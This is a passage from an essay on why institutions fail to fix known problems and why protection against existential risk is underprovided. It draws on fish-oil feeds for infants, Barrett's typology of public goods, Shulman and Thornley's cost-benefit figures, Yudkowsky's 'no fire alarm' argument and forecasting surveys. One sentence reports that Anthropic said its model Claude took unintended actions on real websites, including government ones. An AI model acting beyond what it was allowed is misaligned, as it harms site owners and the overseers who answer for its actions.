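| Researchers | Little credit for a large trial that repeats an earlier one | Worse stable state |
| Drug companies and their investors | Slow, expensive approval, and doubt that others will fund new drugs | Deciders don't benefit; worse stable state |
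| Parents and voters | No way to tell a sound warning from a crank's | Knowledge doesn't travel |
| Politicians | A risk of looking foolish, for little personal gain | Deciders don't benefit; worse stable state |

He concludes that paying for a large trial wouldn't have been enough, since doctors might not have heard about the result and the law would still have stood in the way. But the American approval process seems to have mattered much more than the other obstacles in the table for getting the drug to babies. Omegaven already had approval in Europe, where researchers compete for the same journals and voters presumably know no more about fatty acids.

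The small size of the market also matters. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that about a thousand American infants a year are born with short bowel syndrome, and that two thirds of them develop the liver disease. The cost of approval would have to be spread over fewer than 700 new patients a year.

### What happened after 2017

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven in July 2018, the year after Yudkowsky's book came out, and its manufacturer put it on general sale in the United States that December (Fresenius Kabi, 2018). FDA staff explained the decision in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018). The agency approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had cholestasis. The evidence came from two single-hospital trials that doctors had started on their own initiative, which compared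 children on Omegaven with earlier patients on soybean oil. The FDA considered these trials too weak to show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, or even that it was no worse.

The FDA is also unconvinced by explanations like Yudkowsky's. Its label for the drug, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised May 2023), states that nobody has shown that the patients' results come from the balance of omega-6 and omega-3, or that Omegaven prevents the disease. Children in the two trials received at most 1 gram of fish oil per kilogram of body weight a day, while the comparison group could receive up to 3 grams of soybean oil. The children in the trials may have done better partly because they got less fat, a possibility that *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil* also raises. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease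 in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) lists vitamin E and plant sterols as possible factors alongside the fatty acids.

For infants who already have liver disease, the results mostly favour fish oil but are hard to interpret. gutsandgrowth's *Parenteral nutrition the scar remains* (2021) summarises a study by Gura and colleagues in which cholestasis cleared up in 65 per cent of 189 children on fish oil and 16 per cent of 73 earlier patients on soybean oil. The FDA's label also lists 189 children in the two trials behind the approval, so the study probably covers the same children and isn't independent confirmation. Costa, Iannotta and colleagues (2018), in *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis*, found no benefit when they switched 26 very premature Italian infants to fish oil. Recovery took 45 days on average, against 43 for earlier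 infants who had stayed on soybean oil.

Randomised trials are better evidence, but few have been done in sick infants. Kapoor, Malviya and Soll (2019), in *Systematic review of lipid emulsions for intravenous nutrition in preterm infants*, found two, with 40 infants in total. Cholestasis was about half as common with fish oil, but the reviewers rated this evidence very low quality. Across all 29 trials in their review, with 2,037 premature infants, no fat was clearly better than another at preventing the disease. In *Systematic review of lipid emulsions for intravenous nutrition in term and late preterm infants* (2019), which covers infants born closer to term, the same reviewers found that three of the six trials that supplied data had stopped early.

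Researchers have since run larger prevention trials of oil mixtures that contain some fish oil. In *Effects of mixed oil emulsion on short-term clinical outcomes in premature infants*, a Chinese trial with 465 infants, a blood marker of poor bile flow reached the warning level in 6.0 per cent of infants on such a mixture and 11.3 per cent of those on a mixture without fish oil. *Safety and Efficacy of a Composite Lipid Emulsion with Fish Oil* (Abrams, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixture containing fish oil with pure soybean oil in 161 infants likely to need at least four weeks of intravenous feeding. In the first four weeks, 2 of 83 infants on the mixture and 3 of 78 on soybean oil developed cholestasis, too few cases to draw a conclusion. By day 84, the soybean group had nine cases and the mixture group still had two.

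Fish oil probably helps, particularly when infants need these feeds for a long time, but Yudkowsky was too sure of how it works and how many deaths it would prevent. His account partly predicts the thin evidence, since it implies that few researchers will run a large trial to confirm an earlier one. Trials are still often tiny. *Developmental outcomes after soybean oil vs mixed‐oil intravenous lipid emulsions in neonates* (Huff and Vanderpool, 2025) followed up a trial that began with 24 infants. But there are also more innocent explanations, since the condition is rare and a doctor who believes that fish oil saves lives will be reluctant to let chance decide which babies get it.

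### The infections that stopped being a good example

For years Yudkowsky had used a different medical failure as his example. A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein. By his figures, infections from these lines killed 60,000 Americans a year and made another 200,000 ill, who cost $10 billion to treat. A five-item checklist, with steps such as washing your hands before touching the line, could cut infections by half or more. Hospitals knew this but mostly didn't enforce the checklist.

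When he looked up the figures again in 2015, infections had fallen by 43 per cent nationwide, although only some hospitals had adopted the precautions. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, had linked federal payments to hospitals with reducing these infections. That probably helped, and it fits the first family of causes well, because hospitals already knew how to prevent the infections and the government gave them a financial reason to do it.

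Anaesthesia is a similar case. Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky quotes, write that deaths under anaesthesia stayed at more than a hundred times their present rate for over two decades, despite extensive research. The rate fell after a 1978 article treated the deaths as a matter of human error and the profession set standards in the 1980s. Anaesthetists who ignored the standards were much more likely to lose in court.

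An inadequate equilibrium is stable only while the payoffs and beliefs that support it stay the same, and in all three medical cases these eventually changed. The cases are not a representative sample, because people who write about such failures tend to pick ones with a known remedy, which are also the easiest to repair. Even so, the repairs took years or decades, and patients died in the meantime. Reformers could count those deaths to see whether a remedy was working.

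### Are people as trapped as the models suggest?

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks stories like these leave out most of what people do about their problems. His reply to Alexander begins with the imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks and kill anyone who objects. He imagines you telling your family over dinner that the system is nonsense. They are supposed to kill you, but they are your family and they agree with you, so your household stops following the rule. Each of you then talks to a friend, and the idea spreads until nobody obeys.

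The story depends on nearly everyone keeping the secret. If each conversation carries a 2 per cent risk of betrayal, someone who has five will probably not be betrayed, but someone who has a hundred has only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding it. The story also depends on a family gaining by stopping even if the rest of the country carries on. By contrast, a family that moved alone to a better version of Craigslist would find nobody to trade with.

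His other main example, borrowed from Alexander, is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each one's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If they all install filters at $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then removes his filter makes $999, and the others soon follow him. Ricón proposes a contract that binds nobody until everyone has signed, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Each farmer then has a reason to sign, because he earns $700 a month if the contract takes effect and nothing if his refusal blocks it.

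One farmer can still hold out. If he demands $100 a month from each of the other 999 before he signs, he makes $100,600 a month and they each make $600, which is still better for them than no deal. Every farmer would prefer to be the one who holds out. Ricón recognizes this and leaves the court to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake. His solution therefore depends on an authority that everyone on the lake already has to obey. One of his readers made a related point about Port Lameron Harbour, a real fishery where local fishermen defend their waters against outsiders.

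Ricón is also right that Alexander groups together problems with different causes. If a factory owner doesn't care whether the building is safe, the danger to workers comes from what the owner wants, and better coordination among owners wouldn't remove it. Most real dealings are also repeated, among people who care at least a little about each other, which makes cooperation easier. But he accepts that education and science are real traps, and both depend on prestige. Norms can hold a bad arrangement in place as firmly as a good one. Scientists deal with each other for decades and have strong norms, but one of those norms is respect for certain journals.

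The medical cases support him on whether people can escape, and Yudkowsky on how long it takes. Yudkowsky concluded from the persistence of soybean oil that "literally nobody" with the necessary ability and motives thought saving these babies was the most important thing they could do. He can't have known that, and his conclusion gives too little credit to the doctors in Boston and Texas who obtained the fish oil and treated hundreds of children with it. Doctors' own trials also gave the FDA the data it used to approve the drug. But their persistence didn't make the fish oil generally available until a regulator acted. Hospitals, similarly, had a new reason to prevent infections once the government tied money to the results. The fishermen also have a court above them. Governments that share a danger have no comparable authority over them, so they have to make any binding rules themselves.

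## Why protection against existential risk is underprovided

Governments have no authority above them, so each decides for itself how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Nearly everyone who would benefit from a good decision lives in another country or hasn't been born yet.

### Foreigners and descendants

Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it helped to pay. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the worst biological threats, argues that preventing them mostly fits the textbook definition. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of preventing a pandemic, and one country's safety doesn't reduce the safety available to others. There are minor exceptions, since masks and antibiotics can run out, and a country that develops a vaccine can sell it for profit.

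Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that the benefit of reducing extinction risk is also spread over time, which further weakens the incentive to pay for it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so 96 per cent of the people alive today whom it protects by reducing that risk are foreigners. If humanity lasts another 10,000 years and births continue at about 130 million a year, another 1.3 trillion people will be born. Today's Americans would then make up less than 0.03 per cent of those who benefit.

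Countries can bargain with each other, but future people can't bargain, vote, buy insurance or sue, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, notes in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He adds that they can't compensate us for protecting them. That is slightly too strong, because a government can borrow for thirty years to pay for safer laboratories, and people who are now infants will repay part of the debt. But those infants can't offer to do so, and somebody alive today has to decide for them.

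How much weight future people should get is partly a moral question. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, which adds up all the wellbeing there will ever be, the lives that never happen could be most of the loss. Even on the total view, economists' usual discount rates give those lives almost no weight. At 5 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, which Leigh thinks few people would accept.

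### Whose effort counts

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into three types by who has to provide them. His 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* also has a chapter on mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

| Type | Who must act | What one refusal does | Existential risks that fit |
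|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable country, or a few together | Nothing, if another capable country acts | Asteroid strikes; finding a vaccine for an engineered disease |
| Weakest link | Every country | Can undo everyone else's work | Release of an engineered pathogen |
| Total effort | Enough countries to shift the total | Adds that country's share of the harm | Extreme climate change |
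| Mutual restraint | Every country capable of the dangerous act | Gives the others a reason to stop holding back | Arms races; races to build advanced AI |

Protection that depends on a single best effort should be the easiest to get. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it, for about $325 million, without needing other countries to do the same. Barrett argues that somebody will probably supply such a good if one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. An American charity paid for research on polio vaccines because Americans feared polio, and the rest of the world got the vaccines too. Diseases that only affect poor countries have no such sponsor, but extinction would kill the rich as well. Even so, Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* that shares its title, expects these goods to be undersupplied, because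 each government that could pay would rather another one did.

For a weakest-link good, a country's spending on prevention at home may achieve very little. Suppose 189 countries each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of releasing a catastrophic pathogen, and one careless country has a one-in-100 chance. The total risk is about 1.2 per cent a year, and the careless country accounts for more than four fifths of it. If the other 189 halved their risks, the total would fall only to about 1.1 per cent. Barrett expects countries in this position to spend less on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. That is sensible for each country, but it makes an attack more likely.

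Total-effort goods usually get some voluntary contributions. The first cuts in pollution cost almost nothing, so a country may make them for its own sake. But each country stops too early, like the landowner whose flood wall was too low. When one country cuts pollution, others may do less, and polluting industries can move to countries that haven't acted. Small countries matter little because, like Anomaly's examples of Monaco and Montenegro, they emit too little greenhouse gas to make a difference.

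Mutual restraint is often a prisoner's dilemma, so promises alone won't hold. Barrett argues that a threat to punish defectors must be severe and credible, and that larger groups find it harder to make such a threat. If two countries agree to stop polluting a lake and one starts again, the other is better off polluting too, so its threat to do so is credible. If one of a hundred countries leaves an agreement, the other ninety-nine may only hurt themselves by abandoning it. In an arms race between two rivals, the threat to resume building weapons is credible, but carrying it out brings back the danger both wanted to avoid.

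Most existential risks involve more than one of these types. Securing every laboratory against an engineered pandemic is a weakest-link problem, inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, and watching for new diseases depends on how much of the world takes part. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* suggests that advanced AI may be a weakest-link risk, because one country that doesn't cooperate could endanger everyone. A reliable way to make AI safe might come from a single laboratory, but every developer of dangerous systems would have to use it.

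Countries also have to agree that they want the good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning as a global public good when many people don't object to such cloning. Almost everybody wants to avoid extinction, but a government that doubts a particular danger may not want to give up a profitable technology to reduce it.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Herdsmen who ruin one pasture by overgrazing can agree on limits before they ruin the next. In his public lecture *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that rare catastrophes are a different type of problem, because societies can't learn from experience how to manage them. He names three causes of neglect: unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

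People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it (the availability heuristic), and nobody can recall a human extinction. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, by Leigh's figures, so insurers can price the risk and cities know roughly how many fire engines to buy. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the writer Bryan Walsh, who thinks people rely on emotional memories over hard numbers, and existential risks have left no such memories.

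Experience of smaller disasters doesn't reliably lead governments to prepare for larger ones. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all gave governments some warning of what a new disease could do, but Leigh notes that many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing when COVID arrived. Governments have also acted on risks they had no experience of. Nobody alive has seen a large asteroid strike, yet astronomers search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Asteroids leave craters and follow predictable orbits, so scientists can make defensible estimates of the danger, and one space agency can do much of the work.

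Mass numbing is the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. A person who would make sacrifices to save one stranger doesn't feel a billion times more strongly about a billion strangers. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of charitable giving, where the donors are in no danger. It may apply less to a disaster that would also kill the person deciding and their children, though it is hard to convince people that such a disaster could happen.

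Underdeterrence means that the usual penalties for recklessness don't work. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could sue or collect damages afterwards. These include extinction and any disaster bad enough to stop the courts from working. People who destroyed the world would die too, but Weil points out that this would deter them much less than having to answer for eight billion deaths.

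Legal liability becomes too small a deterrent well before a disaster reaches the scale of extinction. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible, and that no plausible insurance policy could cover it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has an incentive to spend only about a hundredth of what the risk would justify on prevention.

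### What a small cut in risk is worth

Yudkowsky judges a system's adequacy by what it gets for its money. Suppose a country of 340 million people could cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 340,000 lives on average. If the country values each life at $10 million, the reduction is worth $3.4 trillion.

Governments already use calculations like this when they write safety rules. They look at how much people will pay for a smoke alarm, or how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

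*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, makes a more careful calculation for the United States. It considers disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, or at least five ninths of humanity. Cutting the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Assuming the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion, or nearly $2,000 for each American.

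They estimate that a suitable programme would cost less than $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American. Their itemised costs come to $319.6 billion over the decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and sewage | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
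| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The programme passes the test even on these cautious assumptions. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so it passes without counting foreigners or future generations. If the programme cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit would be more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate as well, the benefit would be more than twenty times the cost.

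Other calculations justify spending far more. Leigh describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which some versions justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. The baseline version justifies more than 8 per cent. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's whole programme averages at most $40 billion.

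Some precautions fail a cost-benefit test, though. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, thought that better warnings before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would probably have been worth the money, but that moving people away from most coasts would not. The test is whether protection costs less per year than the expected yearly loss it prevents. If a tsunami does $10 billion of damage once a century, the expected loss is $100 million a year, so a precaution that costs $1 billion a year isn't worth buying.

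### Why free riding is only part of the explanation

Governments have spent much less than Shulman and Thornley recommend. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic defences, but Congress did not approve the programme. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of about $1.4 million, and recommended $80 million. 80,000 Hours' *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods* also describes the convention as underfunded and weakly enforced. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research. Spending on AI safety may have grown a great deal since, but Shulman and Thornley's allowance for the decade is five hundred times the size of those grants.

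Spending isn't proportional to the estimated risks either. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in ten for AI and one in a million for asteroids and comets, yet NASA's asteroid mission cost about sixteen times as much as those AI safety grants. These are only two items of spending, and space missions are expensive, but the estimated risks differ by a factor of 100,000.

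Free riding would explain why the United States does too little to protect the rest of the world, but it doesn't easily explain why the country does too little to protect Americans. In Olson's terms, the United States is the large landowner who gains enough from the flood wall to build it alone. If the programme is worth $646 billion to Americans and costs $400 billion, their government should pay for it even if every other country refuses. A world in which nobody pays would then not be a Nash equilibrium if governments served their own citizens.

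Anomaly suggests that several large countries might each be waiting for another to pay, which could explain some delay. But the benefits of eradicating smallpox were much less speculative. Barrett's chapter gives an estimate that eradication saved the United States $150 million a year, mainly because Americans no longer needed vaccination. International aid for the campaign totaled $98 million, so the United States could have paid all of it and recovered the money in about eight months. Instead, voluntary contributions were "miserly", in Barrett's word, and the campaign nearly failed.

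The better explanation is that the people who make decisions in government often gain little from making them well. Leigh points out that a government is on the news every day when it responds to a pandemic, but has nothing dramatic to show for preventing one. Voters have little reason to study the subject, because one vote won't change the policy. A minister who spends $40 billion a year on prevention suffers politically right away, and may have left office long before anyone could tell whether it was worth it.

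A large country could therefore do a good deal by reforming its own budget, without waiting for a treaty. It could develop vaccines, monitor its sewage and pay for safety research on its own, and measures like these make up most of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. However well each government serves its own citizens, securing laboratories in other countries and ending an arms race would still require cooperation.

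### How much depends on guesswork

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. Ord's estimates are judgements about events that have never happened, and other people's estimates differ widely. On the cautious figures above, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the total. If the true risk is only a tenth as large, the programme has to cut it by a third to break even.

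Pandemic measures can pass a cost-benefit test without any estimate of the risk of extinction. COVID cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year to the country. The pandemic measures cost only slightly less than that, and the rate of one per century is based on very few events. But the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

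The pandemic measures make up about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs. The other $20 billion, for measures against nuclear war and AI risks, would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in about one decade out of 32,000. This threshold is so low that the size of the risk hardly matters unless it is extremely small, and whether the measures help at all matters more.

It is harder to establish that Shulman and Thornley's programme would work. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a disaster in at least one of them. This makes the claim easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for it. Some measures could backfire. Leigh warns that the same biological tools can help people design both vaccines and pathogens, so research meant for defence could teach somebody how to attack.

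Some measures also cost little money but may require a government to give up something else it values. Shulman and Thornley's list includes Ord's proposal that the United States stop keeping its land-based missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack. This would cost very little and reduce the chance that a false alarm starts a war. But a government that believes those missiles deter its enemies would see the change as a serious loss, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of such measures.

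## Recognising a danger that has never happened

A calculation like Shulman and Thornley's can only persuade a government that already takes the danger seriously. Governments learn to take most dangers seriously by experiencing them, but nobody survives an extinction to learn from it. Suppose a thousand civilisations each run a one-in-ten risk of extinction every century. After ten centuries about 350 are left, and none of them has an extinction in its history, just as if there had been no risk. They can study near misses and smaller disasters, though they will probably disagree about what these prove.

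### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will ever signal to everyone that it is time to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. When three real students sat together, only three of eight groups reported the smoke, even though it grew thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it 98 per cent of the time. The students were all trying to look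 calm while glancing at the others, who also looked calm.

Yudkowsky thinks people misunderstand what a fire alarm is for. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing bell, and he can't recall any alarm that went off for a real fire. But an alarm creates common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He infers that people who hesitate over smoke are mostly afraid of embarrassment.

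At the time, some AI researchers were saying that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. Yudkowsky replies with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start planning that day. Anyone who preferred to wait should give the others a schedule of what to do later and when.

He also doubts that anyone would know when to stop waiting. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told his brother that it was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he ran one at the University of Chicago, and physicists outside the project could still have thought it was decades off. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, and most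 forecasts come from people who know less than they do.

Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with their present tools. Yudkowsky reckoned that a single graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He suspected that many confident forecasts had no reasoning behind them. When a panel of well-known researchers at one conference agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held by only a few months, since language models passed 80 per cent in mid-2019.

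His best evidence is a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, a forecast that moves by 77 years with the wording of the question isn't very useful.

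Yudkowsky's examples are selective, because he picked inventions that arrived sooner than their inventors expected. Practical fusion power, by contrast, still hasn't arrived after decades of predictions. He concedes that many people who said "fifty years" were right, and argues only that they had the same evidence and the same confidence as those who were wrong.

He adds what he calls the law of continued failure: an institution that ignores a plain danger won't suddenly become competent after the next warning. This is too strong, since American hospitals ignored a cheap checklist for years and then cut infections when the government gave them a reason to. Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, a group could agree on a signal in advance and rehearse its response.

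### How the prediction has held up

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has since done all of these without convincing people in general that AGI was close. The explainer suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, but no consensus followed. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics, shortly before the end, pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about whether AGI is close. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On the same day Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani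 and Arvind Narayanan argued, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the pace of AI's effects would depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about how embarrassing it would be to worry about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, reported by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who raises the subject at dinner in 2026 is unlikely to be the only person there who is worried. Yudkowsky did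 allow that the signs might become blatant very shortly before AGI arrived, so these polls are consistent with what he wrote if AGI is now close.

It is hard to say how much the accidents of 2026 contributed. Both polls came after the July incident at OpenAI, but neither compares answers to the same question from before and after it. AP-NORC published its poll the day before Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies. An earlier rise in concern is clearer in surveys by the Pew Research Center, which regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. Just under 40 per cent were more concerned in 2021 and 2022, compared with 52 per cent in August 2023. ChatGPT had come out in between. A product people could try for themselves may have worried them more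 than any accident they read about.

Answering a pollster is also much easier than leaving the building. People who are somewhat concerned may still oppose any precaution that requires a sacrifice, and neither question covered what they would give up.

### May an outsider overrule the experts?

A person who sees smoke while everyone else sits still has to decide how far to trust their own judgement. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argues that they should usually trust it very little. He thinks your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally capable person, and for much less than an expert's. Lewis, who studied catastrophic biological risks professionally, published the essay in the same month as Yudkowsky's book.

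Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80 per cent sure it is an oak and Beatrice only 40 per cent. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60 per cent, and Lewis argues that Adam should too, because the only reason left to favour Adam's figure is that it is his own. Averaging helps more in bigger groups. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as a typical single guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. This case for averaging does not extend to an amateur and an expert, whose views Lewis compares to a sundial and an atomic clock.

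Yudkowsky's catalogue of bad incentives explains why experts can go wrong together, but Lewis replies, "How are you better?" A drug company wants evidence that its product works, and that evidence is easier to find if the product does work, so even a badly biased industry is right more often than chance. Most crackpots can also explain why the establishment ignores them. Lewis thinks people with a reputation for being right when everyone else is wrong resemble venture capitalists, who have some spectacular successes but lose most of their bets.

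Robin Hanson comes to a similar view from the theory of disagreement. Two people who both want the truth, and who know this about each other, shouldn't be able to predict which way they will disagree. On Overcoming Bias he accepts that institutions are often broken, but denies that this helps an outsider pick the right side when experts disagree. To do that, the outsider has to judge evidence better than the experts in the dispute, not just better than the general public. Yudkowsky thinks that studying probability theory and common biases gives people such an edge. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that the edge exists in practice or is large enough.

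Yudkowsky would first ask what happens to people who misjudge the danger. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book, he defers completely to the stock market on next month's share prices, because thousands of traders can profit from correcting any error. A single committee runs the Bank of Japan. Its governors earn no bonus if the economy grows, and an investor who spots their mistake can't correct it or make money from it. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't have been very surprised to find the governors either competent or incompetent, and he felt free to believe economists such as Scott Sumner, who argued that the bank was holding the economy back by creating too little money.

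In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank of Japan began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real growth promptly reached 2.3 per cent "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP" (real gross domestic product), and says trillions of dollars were at stake.

### What happened in Japan

Part of this example does not match the official data. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. Output grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation, which the Bank of Japan wanted to raise to 2 per cent, stayed well below that until 2022.

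Comparing growth in two periods is a poor test of a policy, because growth might have slowed without it. Hausman and Wieland (2014) estimated that the Japanese government's whole economic programme added 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013, and that monetary policy alone accounted for up to one point. In a review published in December 2024, the Bank of Japan estimated that its easing raised GDP by 1.3 to 1.8 per cent but failed to anchor people's expectations of inflation at 2 per cent, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) gives similar figures from a staff study, with inflation higher by up to 0.7 points on average. The bank was assessing its own policy, and an economist quoted by Arab News complained that it paid too little attention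 in the review to side effects such as the weaker yen.

If Japan's economy produces roughly $5 trillion a year, a gain of 1.3 to 1.8 per cent is worth $65 billion to $90 billion annually, or somewhat under $1 trillion over the eleven years of the policy. Nobody has tested whether a bolder policy would have gained more, though Yudkowsky could argue that it would have, and that the bank did too little, since it missed its target. He probably predicted the direction of the policy's effect correctly but got its size wrong, and he misread the figures that he thought had proved him right.

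This case doesn't strongly support either side. An amateur did pick the better side in a dispute with a central bank, but Nobel laureates and Japan's own government were already on that side. Sumner is also more modest than his admirer. Lewis quotes him as saying that economists should search for the truth independently, but that an economist who became dictator should carry out the profession's consensus, because "there is nothing special about our view".

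Lewis builds on this by recommending that people keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also allows for everybody else's. They can argue in public for the first and act on the second. This works well if there is a consensus to act on. Lewis admits that in the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, while the physicists building one knew better. He also says that his own subject, catastrophic biological risk, hardly has established experts yet. For existential risks in general, it is also unclear whose opinion to defer to.

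### Experts and forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives the median answers of the superforecasters and, for each danger, of the experts who specialise in it.

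| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

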